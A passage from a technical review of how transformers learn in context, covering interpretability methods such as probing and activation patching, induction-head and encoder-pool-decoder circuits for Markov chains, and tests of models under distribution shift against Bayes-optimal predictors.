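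The second assumption is a substantial departure from Bayes' rule, since the learner discounts its evidence by a fitted power. The averaging formula also departs from the rule because its weights on M and G depend only on training and stay fixed throughout a prompt. A Bayesian who was unsure which predictor was right would also update those weights with each example, as in the mixtures that Panwar and colleagues studied. After several examples that fit none of the training tasks, nearly all the weight should go to G. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to prompts from training tasks, where this difference is harder to see, and they leave new tasks for future work.

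The objection of Raventós and colleagues holds against the specific theory they tested, because the models don't behave as the prior over listed tasks predicts. The broader account is harder to refute, since it can explain a departure from one prior by adding another. It is useful when it predicts something in advance, such as how the time until memorization grows with the number of tasks.

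## Examining the model's internal computation

Matching an algorithm's predictions doesn't prove that a transformer uses that algorithm, so researchers also examine the transformer's weights and its residual stream, the vectors at each position that successive layers update. *PatchLens* (2026) divides their techniques into observational ones, which read the internal state without altering it, and interventional ones, which change it and measure the effect on the output.

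### Methods, from weaker to stronger evidence

Reading the weights works best in very small models. For a single layer of linear attention, von Oswald and colleagues could compare the trained matrices directly with those of a gradient step. In deeper models, many sets of matrices compute the same function, since a later layer can undo a rotation or rescaling from an earlier one. The weights also don't show which computations matter on actual prompts.

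Attention patterns are specific to a prompt. They show which positions a head takes information from, but not what that information is or whether later layers use it. A head can put all its attention on one position and still copy almost nothing if the value vector there is close to zero.

A probe's success or failure at decoding a quantity doesn't establish whether later layers use it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compares candidate algorithms for predicting sequences with hidden states. The quantities of a bigram predictor, which uses only pairs of neighboring tokens, were easy to decode, but a softened n-gram model had the strongest causal effect. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of in-context learning in 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, internal vectors steered the output even though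 three decoding methods had failed to find the answer.

*Ablation* removes a component to test whether the model's predictions depend on it. Researchers usually replace the component's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. If the predictions get worse, the component normally carries something useful, but the test doesn't identify what. Ablation can also push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the damage may exceed the component's ordinary contribution.

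In *activation patching*, researchers replace a component's output on one prompt with its output on another, the donor. If the two prompts differ in only one respect and the prediction switches to the donor's answer, the component carries information about that difference. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites methodological work showing that the result depends on the choice of prompts, the size of the replaced piece and the measure of behavior. According to that work, patching gives evidence that a component contributes causally in one setup, but it doesn't explain the whole algorithm. In regression, for example, a donor with the same inputs and doubled labels should double the prediction under least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent, so a patch that doubles the prediction doesn't show which of them the model uses.

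### A textbook solution that the network did not use

Darade and Thorat trained transformers on a problem with an explicit formula. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the network must output the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For N = 500, B = 8 and D = 1, the quotient is 62.5, which rounds down to 62, and dividing 62 by 8 leaves a remainder of 6. (In base 8, 500 is 764.) Three ten-layer models answered 99.8% of questions correctly on combinations of number and base that were not in the training data.

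The formula suggests that the network might first compute Bᴰ, then the quotient, then the remainder. Results from linear probes were consistent with this order, but probes also recovered much of the same information from untrained networks with random weights, in some cases almost as well. In the trained network, probes at the token that gives D recovered Bᴰ perfectly after the first layer and the quotient with an R² of 0.96 after the third. Probes recovered the answer best at the output positions in the last layer.

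Darade and Thorat then blocked the output positions from attending to the D token. Blocking this connection in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%. Blocking it only from the third layer onward left accuracy at 91%, but blocking it from the second layer onward reduced accuracy to 35%. The network therefore relied mostly on information it got from the D token in early layers, before the quotient was easiest to decode.

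To test what information the output positions used from the D token, patching gave them that token's keys and values from a donor prompt in every layer. If the donor for the example above has N = 300, its quotient is 37.5, so a network that used the quotient would change its answer from 6 to 5. In the experiment, donors with a different N or B changed no answers. When the donor had a different D, 99.8% of the answers switched to the donor's. The D token's vector contained the quotient, but the output positions used only the digit position.

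Darade and Thorat searched for a smaller circuit and found that N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes. The models still got 93% of the answers right with about a fifth of the candidate attention connections. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, so the network may still compute something like the formula at those positions.

The model probably has this design because training presented N, B and D in all six possible orders. A token in this kind of transformer can use only what comes before it, and D follows both other numbers in just two of those orders. In the other four, the D token can't contain the quotient. The output positions come after all three numbers in every order, so the model can always combine the numbers there.

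### Four strategies for predicting Markov chains

Markov chains allow similar tests of in-context learning, with candidate strategies that can be fully specified. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward blocks, mostly on chains with two or three states. Every sequence came from a new chain. During training, the models first gave all states equal probability, then predicted from how often each state had occurred in the sequence. After a sudden drop in the loss, they predicted from how often each state had followed the current one.

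In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used ten states and fixed lists of 4 to 2,048 chains, so their models could also memorize the chains. They described the models' behavior with four strategies. Each strategy either memorizes or generalizes, and uses the frequencies of either single states or pairs of states.

To compare the strategies, suppose there are three states and two training chains. In chain 1, each step moves forward around the cycle A → B → C → A with probability 0.8 and backward with probability 0.2. Chain 2 has these probabilities reversed. The prompt is A B C A C A, and the two generalizing strategies use a pseudo-count of 1.

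| Strategy | Basis of the prediction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state generalizing | How often each state occurred | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Pair generalizing | What followed earlier A's | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Single-state memorizing | Which training chain fits the state frequencies | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pair memorizing | Which training chain fits the transitions | 0 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

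Both chains visit all three states equally often in the long run, so the state frequencies can't be used to distinguish them. But four of the five transitions go forward, so chain 1 is 64 times as likely as chain 2.

Park and colleagues used two behavioral tests. In the first, they shuffled a sequence, which preserves the state frequencies but destroys the pairs, so it mainly affects models that use pairs. In the second, they tested for memorization by giving a model sequences from a new chain and checking whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random chains. They also found that a weighted average of the four strategies reproduced the models' predictions almost perfectly. Weights fitted on training chains also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall during training.

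Making the vectors four times as long raised the number of training chains needed for the pair-generalizing strategy from 64 to 1,024. Park and colleagues found preliminary evidence about the mechanism. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from the feed-forward neurons when a model was memorizing, but not when it was using the pair-generalizing strategy.

### Tracing the circuits

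In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy looked for the circuit behind each strategy. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of up to 256 states from K chains, each with ten possible states. Each layer had one attention head and one feed-forward block, and the transformers used vectors of 64 numbers.

Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to a later block is a sum of separate contributions. Gibson and colleagues treated each contribution as one of 23 connections in a graph. They cut one connection at a time by replacing the vector it carried with the average over 512 sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. They then kept the connections with the largest effects and cut all the others at once, to check whether the remaining circuit could still perform the task. Finally, they tried adding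 and removing single connections.

Both single-state circuits start by averaging over the whole sequence in the first attention layer. In the generalizing circuit, the first feed-forward block turns this average directly into a prediction. In the memorizing circuit, both feed-forward blocks combine the average with the current state and retrieve the transition probabilities of a training chain.

**The induction head.** This circuit produces the pair-generalizing strategy. On the prompt A B C A C A, it works as follows:

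1. The first attention layer copies the preceding state into each position. The second position then contains "B, preceded by A", and the fifth contains "C, preceded by A".
2. The second attention layer compares the current state, A, with these copies. The second and fifth positions match.
3. It averages the states at the matching positions, which gives half B and half C.
4. The last feed-forward block converts the frequencies into logarithms of probabilities.

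Ordinary induction heads in language models retrieve what followed the most recent occurrence of a token. Edelman and colleagues call the version in their models *statistical* because it uses all earlier occurrences. They constructed weights for it that divide each vector into three parts, for the current state, the preceding state and the result. Their trained models had the same attention patterns as this construction, while one-layer models never learned the pair strategy. The circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced differs slightly from the construction because most of the circuit's information passes through the first feed-forward block, which an induction head doesn't need.

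The average does not indicate how many matches it comes from, so a network that applies the exact pseudo-count formula also needs some information about the number of matches, although this makes little difference in long sequences.

**The encoder-pool-decoder circuit.** This circuit produces the pair-memorizing strategy. It too begins by copying the preceding state into each position, but then it identifies the chain:

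1. The first feed-forward block encodes each pair of neighboring states as a vector. In the example, a single number would be enough, +1 for a forward step and −1 for a backward step. The five pairs become +1, +1, +1, −1 and +1.
2. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, which gives 0.6.
3. The second feed-forward block combines the average with the current state. A positive average points to chain 1, where B usually follows A, so B gets a high probability.

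The first feed-forward block is essential here. Without it, the code for each pair would be the sum of a vector for the earlier state and a vector for the later state. The average of these sums depends only on how often each state occurs, so it would be nearly the same for A B C A B C as for A C B A C B, which runs in the opposite direction.

Gibson and colleagues call the pooled average a *task vector* and tested its role by patching. When they inserted a task vector from a sequence generated by another chain, the model used that chain to predict what would follow the original sequence's current state. In the example, a task vector from chain 2 would make C the most likely state after A. They also trained linear decoders on the task vectors, compared them with several baselines, and found that the vectors encoded which chain was probable, not the transition frequencies.

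These small circuits don't fully explain every model. In the models with 64 or 128 chains, the memorizing circuit performed poorly until Gibson and colleagues restored many more connections, although patching the task vector still worked. They associate the extra connections with models that generalize before they memorize, but they estimate that this begins at about 94 chains. It therefore doesn't explain why the 64-chain model also needed the extra connections.

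Pair generalizing does not always require an induction head either. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to average uniformly over the sequence, which makes an induction head impossible. Models with vectors of about 100 numbers still went through all four strategies. A vector of that size can hold all 10 × 10 transition frequencies, and the decoder can then select those for the current state.

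### Why the induction head forms suddenly

An induction head has two parts, one that copies preceding states and one that matches them with the current state. Neither is much use without the other, so early training does little to strengthen either. Gibson and colleagues studied this in a simplified transformer in which two numbers, the strengths of copying and matching, determine most of the model's behavior.

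They found that small statistical regularities push both numbers in the right direction. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so the state before the current one helps slightly to predict the next. When they removed this correlation from the data, copying grew with the square of training time, as their theory predicts, instead of in proportion to it.

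The theory also predicts that formation time is proportional to N/log N for sequences of fixed length N. This held in the simplified transformer and in a fuller version that encodes positions similarly, but not with rotary position encodings. The main network uses rotary encodings, so the formula doesn't describe it.

Edelman and colleagues found that the single-state solution also contributes to the delay. When they trained models on chains whose state frequencies gave no useful information, the models learned the pair solution much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. A partial solution that lowers the loss early can therefore delay learning a better one.

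### Two thresholds in the number of chains

With fewer than about 94 chains, the network of Gibson and colleagues began to memorize before an induction head could form, and then never formed one. With more chains, memorization was slower and the induction head came first. They attribute this threshold to competition during training. Suppose the prediction is a mixture of the outputs of two circuits,

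p = θ p₁ + (1 − θ) p₂

Training raises θ, the first circuit's share of the prediction, if that circuit is currently more accurate. The first circuit's gradient is multiplied by θ and the second's by 1 − θ, so once the first circuit supplies 90% of the prediction, the factor for the second is only 0.1. An early lead can therefore determine which circuit dominates, even if the second would eventually be better.

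The results near the threshold fit this account. Of 64 networks that started from different random weights and were trained on 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and others did not form one within 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues then slowed the learning of copying by a factor of ten without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. Giving the network the identity of each chain raised the threshold about tenfold. Slowing copying is the cleaner test, because providing the chain's identity makes the memorizing circuit more accurate as well as faster to learn.

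They place a second threshold at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, the network generalizes first and memorizes later, like the regression models with transient generalization. The time it takes to memorize K chains grew roughly in proportion to (7,000 − K)⁻², which would make it four times as long for 4,000 chains as for 1,000. Above 7,000 chains, they expect the network to keep generalizing indefinitely because it can't represent the chains well enough to benefit from memorizing them.

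To locate the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller model with only the encoder-pool-decoder circuit. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered its threshold about tenfold, while adding one to the encoder made almost no difference. Identifying the chain seems easy compared with retrieving its transition probabilities.

The evidence for the second threshold is weaker, because both estimates in the full network are extrapolations. One comes from the rising time to memorization. The other comes from the share of chains the network memorizes, which falls beyond about 256 chains and would reach zero near 5,000 if it kept falling linearly. The smaller model's runs lasted 400,000 steps, so a model that memorizes very slowly could look like one that can't memorize. The same difficulty arises in the disagreement between Raventós and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues about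 whether generalization lasts.

### Common and new tasks in different directions

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for task vectors in models trained on rolls of biased dice, Markov chains and linear regression. They define the task vector θₖ as the average residual-stream vector in long prompts from task k, minus the average over all tasks. Their hypothesis is that the residual stream at position t is approximately

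hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σₖ βₖ θₖ + ν

where μₜ is the overall average and ν depends on the current token. The weights βₖ are nonnegative and add up to one.

In models trained on three tasks, this formula fitted well in most layers, though less well in the last ones, and the weights closely followed the posterior probabilities of the tasks. Yan and colleagues then replaced the task component with random mixtures, and the outputs moved toward the predictions for the new weights. For dice and Markov chains, the discrepancy fell to about a quarter of its original size. The control was less precise for regression, where the root mean squared error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

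In the second experiment, three common tasks supplied 90% of the training prompts, and a varying number of rare tasks supplied the rest. The vectors for entirely new tasks lay partly in the plane of the three common task vectors when there were few rare tasks, but they were almost perpendicular to that plane when there were many rare tasks.

Yan and colleagues suppressed either the component in this plane or the component in a small perpendicular subspace. The table gives the share of the benefit from in-context learning that each intervention removed. A value above 100% means the model did worse than without any examples.

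| Setting | Plane suppressed: common tasks | Plane suppressed: new tasks | Perpendicular subspace suppressed: common tasks | Perpendicular subspace suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Random perpendicular subspaces of the same size had effects of only 2% to 3%. These interventions are the main evidence for two separate mechanisms. The angle alone is weak evidence, because a random vector in 128 dimensions has on average less than 2% of its squared length in any given plane. But the interventions also have a weakness. For the perpendicular subspace, Yan and colleagues subtracted more than the whole component, which reverses its sign and may take the network outside its normal range.

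Yan and colleagues found the perpendicular subspace by optimizing it on rare tasks, which were part of the training data. Their experiment therefore separates three very common tasks from all others, so the boundary between the mechanisms does not exactly match the division between training tasks and new ones.

When Yan and colleagues added rare tasks while keeping the amount of data per rare task constant, the shift toward generalization disappeared over the range they could test. Wider networks only delayed the shift. Yan and colleagues conclude that the amount of data per task causes the shift, not limited capacity. This conclusion can be consistent with the second threshold of Gibson and colleagues, which concerns whether memorization ever takes over. In their experiments, too, each chain received less data as the number of chains grew, so the slower memorization is not necessarily due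 to limited capacity.

### How much applies to regression

The copying half of the induction head is useful in regression when inputs and labels arrive as separate tokens. The two-layer model of von Oswald and colleagues seemed to learn a copying step that put each label next to its input. The matching half helps little because Gaussian inputs practically never repeat. A softer form of matching could average the labels of similar inputs, but Garg and colleagues found that averaging the labels of the nearest inputs was far less accurate than least squares in 20 dimensions.

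Markov chains also remove the hardest part of regression. Suppose each state is a list with a single 1, and the next state is the label. XᵀX is then a diagonal matrix whose entries N_a count the transitions out of each state. The ridge estimate for a transition from a to b is

N_ab / (N_a + λ)

With λ = 0, this is the average that an induction head computes. Inverting XᵀX only requires dividing by the counts, which softmax attention does when it normalizes its weights. In ordinary regression, the inputs overlap, so XᵀX has nonzero entries off the diagonal. Gradient descent and Newton's iteration handle those entries differently, so a circuit for Markov chains can't show which of them a regression model uses.

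The encoder-pool-decoder design could apply more directly. With Gaussian noise of known variance, both the memorizing predictor and ridge regression depend on the examples only through the sums Xᵀy and XᵀX. A network could compute the products for each example, pool them and decode the result. For eight weights, the two sums contain 44 distinct numbers. But finding these sums with a probe can't show whether the network is memorizing or generalizing. The same applies to the Xᵀy that Akyürek and colleagues recovered.

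The regression models of Yan and colleagues provide direct evidence that common and new tasks depend on different directions in the residual stream. This evidence doesn't identify the solver, because every candidate ends up near the same weights. To identify it, researchers would have to patch an intermediate estimate and follow the error through later layers. For the small matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 4, and a gradient step of 0.2 per example, suppose patching adds an error of 1 to the estimated weights in the direction with eigenvalue 1. Gradient descent should reduce that error to 0.8 after one more step and 0.64 after two. In a network that runs Newton's iteration and calculates the weights from its estimate of the inverse, the same change to the weights should have no effect on later estimates.

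## Changing the kind of data in training and at test

Researchers can also tell candidate algorithms apart without examining a network's internals, by testing the network on data unlike its training data. On the training distribution, any predictor with a loss near the minimum gives nearly the same answers as the Bayes predictor, so a general solver and a rule fitted to one kind of data can look identical. Under a *distribution shift*, a difference between training and test data, the two can give different answers.

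Suppose the training inputs are standard Gaussian numbers and y = wx. Least squares estimates w by Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ², and another rule estimates it by Σxᵢyᵢ / n. In a long prompt the average of x² is close to 1, so both rules give about the same answer, w. If the test inputs are twice as large, least squares still gives w, but the other rule gives about 4w.

Shifts in different parts of the data test different things:

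- A shift in the inputs leaves the right answer for Gaussian tasks unchanged, since ridge regression is the Bayes predictor whatever the inputs. A transformer that had learned ridge regression in general would pass this test.
- A shift in the tasks makes the training prior wrong. The Bayes predictor for the training data may then do badly, so a bad result is no evidence against a Bayesian account.
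- A shift in the noise changes the correct ridge penalty.
- A change of rule within a prompt makes the early examples misleading.

Researchers can also train a new model on different data to see which predictor it learns. Changing only the test data shows how an existing model extrapolates.

### What one linear-attention layer tolerates

In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett calculated how a single layer of linear attention responds to these shifts. From a suitable starting point, training leads the layer to the preconditioned gradient step that Ahn and colleagues found:

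ŷ = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,  Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ/N) I

Here N is the number of examples in a training prompt, M is the number in the test prompt, and Λ is the covariance of the training inputs. Only the average of yᵢxᵢ comes from the test prompt, while Γ is fixed in the weights.

With a single weight, training inputs of variance 1 and N = 40, Γ is 1.05. If the true weight is 3 and the test prompt is very long, the layer gives these estimates:

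| Standard deviation of test inputs | Average of yx | Layer's estimate | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.86 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.43 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 | 25.71 | 3 |

Multiplying the inputs by c multiplies the layer's estimate by c², because the layer divides by Γ, a value it learned in training. Least squares avoids this by dividing by the average of x² in the prompt. Even when the inputs follow the training distribution, the layer's estimate stays 5% too low however many examples the test prompt contains, because Γ includes a correction for prompts of 40 examples. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that the layer's excess error over the best linear predictor shrinks like 1/M + 1/N², where M is the length of the test prompt and N the length of the training prompts, so longer test prompts can't make up for short training prompts.

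The layer works much better on new tasks. Its output is proportional to the labels, so the error is 5% whether the true weight is 3 or 300. The layer can also fit a line to labels that aren't linear in the inputs. If y = x³ and the inputs are standard Gaussian, the average of yx approaches 3, the slope of the best straight line through the origin. The layer's predictions then lie close to that line, though a straight line describes a cubic poorly. An unusual query also does little harm if the prompt is long. For x = 100 and a true weight of 3, the layer predicts 286 instead of 300.

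Label noise averages out in long prompts, but the layer can't adjust to it in short ones. With 40 examples, one standard Gaussian weight and noise of variance 25, the layer trained without noise has an expected squared error of 0.61. The best fixed multiplier for that noise level would give 0.40. Bai and colleagues likewise found that deeper models trained on one noise level did worse on another.

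Robustness to new tasks and queries is therefore not evidence of a flexible algorithm, because it follows from a formula that is linear in both the labels and the query.

### Training on varied inputs

An obvious remedy is to vary the input covariance during training. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett gave every prompt its own variances, drawn independently for each coordinate from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The layer still has only one multiplier a per coordinate. In very long prompts, its average squared error in a coordinate with variance λ is λ(1 − aλ)², and minimizing the expected value gives

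a = E[λ²] / E[λ³] = 2/6 = 1/3

The layer therefore estimates the weight correctly only when λ = 3. Its estimate is a third of the true weight when λ = 1 and twice the true weight when λ = 6. Even with unlimited examples, its expected error is a third of the error from always answering zero. Training has found the best parameters for this layer, but the layer can't represent a rule that adapts to each prompt's variances.

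Deeper networks can at least approximate such a rule. The researchers trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional regression, using either equal input variances or the exponential ones. The models trained on equal variances handled moderately varied test inputs but failed when the test variances were 4 or 9 times as large. The models trained on varied inputs did better at these larger variances, but still did worse than least squares at 9 times the variance.

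This failure is evidence against a solver that fully adjusts to each prompt, but it doesn't distinguish gradient descent from Newton's iteration, because both use constants that training has to set. On the small matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 4, doubling the inputs raises the eigenvalues to 4 and 16. Both methods then diverge in the direction of the larger eigenvalue. A gradient step of 0.2 per example multiplies the error in that direction by −2.2 each time, while Newton's iteration with α = 0.1 starts from an error of −24.6 and squares it at every step.

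The GPT-2 models' error also jumped when a test prompt had more examples than the training prompts, regardless of which inputs they had trained on. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett suspect the position encodings, because training doesn't adjust the encodings of positions beyond the end of the training prompts. A researcher who saw only the jump might wrongly attribute it to the regression algorithm the models had learned.

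### Bursty and rare classes

Regression prompts use freshly drawn tasks, but words in ordinary text keep much of their meaning from one document to the next, so memorizing those meanings helps a model. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) examines which properties of such data lead a model to learn in context when it could also memorize.

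The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence consisted of eight images with their labels, followed by a query image. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character and one other character each appeared three times among the eight examples, so that copying the most common label would not work. Other sequences contained random characters. A model could solve a bursty sequence either by copying the label from the prompt or by using the label it had memorized during training.

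Chan and colleagues used two tests to distinguish these strategies. To test in-context learning, they showed the model two unfamiliar characters, four times each, and randomly labeled one character 0 and the other 1. To test memory, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the examples.

Training on a larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened memory, and so did training on more classes. With 90% bursty sequences, in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, a number reached by rotating and mirroring the images. However, some characters look the same after a rotation, so one image could have several labels in the largest set. A separate experiment showed that giving a character several possible labels also promotes in-context learning, so the improvement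 at 12,800 may not be due to the number of classes alone.

More varied drawings of each character had the same effect, although they made the problem harder. They apparently hindered memorization more than they hindered the use of the prompt.

None of these models was good at both strategies. Chan and colleagues then made some characters far more common than others, following Zipf's law, so that the probability of the character of rank r was proportional to 1/r^α. With α = 0, all characters were equally common and the model learned only in context. With larger exponents, it increasingly relied on memory. At α = 1, it did both well, remembering the ten most common characters and using the prompt for new ones. By the formula, those ten make up about 29% of all draws from 12,800 classes, while the 10,000th character comes up about once in 100,000 draws. The model never memorized the rare ones.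 Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of roughly 1, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training setup.

Later work has largely confirmed the effect. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarizes the evidence that without burstiness, rare tokens and variation within classes, in-context learning appears much later or not at all. It also cites a three-parameter model in which the same properties allow an induction head to form. But Singh and colleagues showed that in-context learning can disappear with longer training, even on the data that produced it.

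The failure of recurrent networks on Omniglot doesn't extend to in-context learning in general. Recurrent networks with as many parameters as the transformers never rose above chance on the in-context test, which suggested that only transformers learn this way. However, Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, cite experiments in which LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, reached the same loss as transformers on randomly generated sequences.

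### Mixtures of function families

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained the network of Garg and colleagues on mixtures of function families. In one mixture, half the prompts came from ordinary linear functions with 20 weights and half from sparse ones with two nonzero weights. The model did about as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone. It needed few extra examples to identify the family, which is consistent with the mixture experiments of Panwar and colleagues.

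Further tests used numbers of nonzero weights that the sparse family did not contain. With about four, the model's predictions lay between those of the two specialized models. The Bayes predictor would instead rule out the sparse family completely, because the labels had no noise and no vector with two nonzero weights can fit 16 examples from a typical vector with four. The network seems to have learned a softer choice between families, which works well on the training data because those prompts are rarely ambiguous.

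Results were much worse for sums of functions. A model trained on straight lines and sine waves in one dimension predicted either kind well. It did reasonably well on examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave when one part dominated, but its predictions became erratic when both contributed substantially. Yadlowsky and colleagues also varied the frequency of the waves. They drew training frequencies from a distribution with mean 1, where a frequency above 5 has a probability of about 2 in 100 million. The model's predictions degraded sharply as the test frequencies became this rare.

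They conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on transformers' ability to generalize. Their experiments support this for the families they tested. However, the results on sums are not evidence against Bayesian prediction, because without noise a sum has probability zero under both families, so Bayes' rule gives no posterior and therefore no prediction.

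Models can sometimes handle tasks that had zero probability in training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies linear tasks whose weight vectors lie in low-dimensional subspaces. A single linear-attention layer trained on vectors from one subspace fails on others. When the training vectors come from several subspaces, the layer can also handle unseen subspaces at angles between them. Experiments with GPT-2 models gave similar results.

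A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose half the training tasks have w = (±1, 0) and the other half w = (0, ±1). These tasks affect the layer only through the average of wwᵀ, which is ½I, the same as for unit vectors pointing in all directions. The best layer is therefore the same in both cases, and it also works for a w that points diagonally. The Bayes predictor for the four training vectors would assume that w is one of them. The layer generalizes here because it is too limited to represent the prior it was trained on.

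### Sources with hidden structure

A stricter test of the Bayesian account is to calculate how well the Bayes predictor would do under a shift and compare the transformer with it. Feder and Urbanke did this for sequences of tokens. They drew new source parameters for each sequence, so a network could learn only the family of sources and its prior from training. They measured log loss in bits and defined *regret* as the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the source's true probabilities. The gap is the transformer's regret minus the Bayes predictor's.

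In the first experiment, one two-layer transformer trained on coins with a 20% or 80% chance of heads, and another trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. On sequences from 20% and 80% coins, the first model's loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the exact Bayes predictors for the same two priors was 2.290 bits, so the right prior improved the transformer's predictions about as much as it improved the exact ones.

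In a *product source*, each token stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own Markov chain. With eight possible values for each, there are 64 tokens. A predictor that treats the tokens as unrelated must estimate 64 × 63 = 4,032 transition probabilities, but one that uses the pairs needs only 2 × 8 × 7 = 112. When the table matching tokens to pairs was fixed throughout training, a two-layer model was within 0.01 bits of the Bayes predictor after 1,024 tokens. Its largest gap was 0.124 bits, after 32 tokens. With the same amount of training, a four-layer model's largest gap was under 0.05 bits.

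The problem is much harder when every sequence has its own secret table. For this version, Feder and Urbanke used 16 tokens, one for each of the 2 × 8 possible pairs. The exact Bayes predictor averages over all 259,459,200 essentially different tables.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret after 1,024 tokens, two runs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143, 0.134 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128, 0.120 |
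| 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.109, 0.075 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107, 0.056 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040, 0.040 |
| Bayes predictor that ignores the pairs | – | 0.124 |
| Bayes predictor for the source | – | 0.038 |

The two-layer models scored within 0.02 bits of a predictor that ignores the pairs, and quadrupling their training helped little. The eight-layer models nearly reached the optimum. The deeper networks also had longer vectors, and the eight-layer ones followed a different learning-rate schedule, so the improvement can't be attributed to depth alone. The two four-layer runs ended with very different results, although they differed only in their random seeds and data.

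The gap is small at the end of the sequence but larger earlier. Over all 1,024 predictions, the eight-layer models' total loss was about 9 bits higher than the Bayes predictor's. For comparison, the Bayes predictor's loss was 27.5 bits higher than it would have been if it had known the table.

Other sources tested whether a network uses information from one context in another. In the *shared-base source*, the transition probabilities out of all 64 tokens are variations on one unknown distribution, so a token that is common after A is likely to be common after B. Two-layer networks had gaps of up to 0.22 bits after 64 tokens, while eight layers and four times the training reduced the gaps to below 0.007 bits. The *uniform-base source* is a control in which the underlying distribution is known to be uniform. A final experiment mixed these two families with the product source. After four tokens,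 the four-layer networks were within about 0.005 bits of the Bayes predictor, which must also infer the family.

### Calculating the cost of a shift in advance

In the most informative test, Feder and Urbanke took a transformer trained on product sources with the fixed table and randomly permuted the 64 token labels in the sequences they gave it. They kept the permutation the same throughout each sequence but gave the model no information about it.

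A smaller source, with the tokens A0, A1, B0 and B1, shows the effect. The letter is random at every step and the digit never changes, so a sequence might be A1 B1 B1 A1, and each token carries one bit of information. Swapping the labels B0 and B1 turns this sequence into A1 B0 B0 A1, in which the digit changes along with the letter. A predictor that treats letters and digits as independent now needs two bits per token, because each looks random on its own. More examples don't help, because the predictor's prior excludes any link between letter and digit.

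For any such source, the permanent cost is

R = H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where U and V are the two parts of the current token as the predictor reads it, U′ and V′ are those of the next token, and H is the entropy in bits. In the example this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

Feder and Urbanke calculated R for their test sources at two values of L, which controls how predictable the chains are. Each row of a transition table is the normalized product of L random probability vectors, so a higher L puts more of the probability on a few next values. For L = 4, R was 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the two-layer transformer had a regret of 2.309 bits, compared with 0.066 on sequences with the usual labels. The regret of 2.309 bits is 0.072 more than R, mostly because R applies to infinitely long sequences. The Bayes predictor had a regret of 2.299 bits after 1,024 tokens, only 0.010 less than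 the transformer's.

Two other tests used ordinary sequences from the training family but evaluated only certain predictions. In one, the current token had just appeared for the first time, so only other contexts could help. The other measured how much a model gains from token order by comparing it with a model trained on shuffled sequences.

| Test | Calculated limit | Bayes predictor | Transformer |
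|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels, L = 1: regret | 0.966 | 1.039 | 1.040 |
| Permuted labels, L = 4: regret | 2.237 | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| New token, shared base, L = 1: bits saved over a uniform guess | – | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| New token, uniform base: loss above a uniform guess | – | 0 | less than 0.001 |
| Token order, shared base, L = 3: bits gained | – | 0.262 | 0.263 |

They also replaced one or both transition tables of a product source after 256 tokens. Because the two chains are independent, the Bayes predictor's extra regret from two new tables should be twice that from one. At L = 4, the transformer's extra regret after 1,024 tokens was 0.350 bits with two new tables, compared with 0.345 bits for twice its extra regret with one. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that this is a weaker test than the label permutation, since any predictor that treats the two chains separately and in the same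 way passes it.

### How far the match supports a Bayesian account

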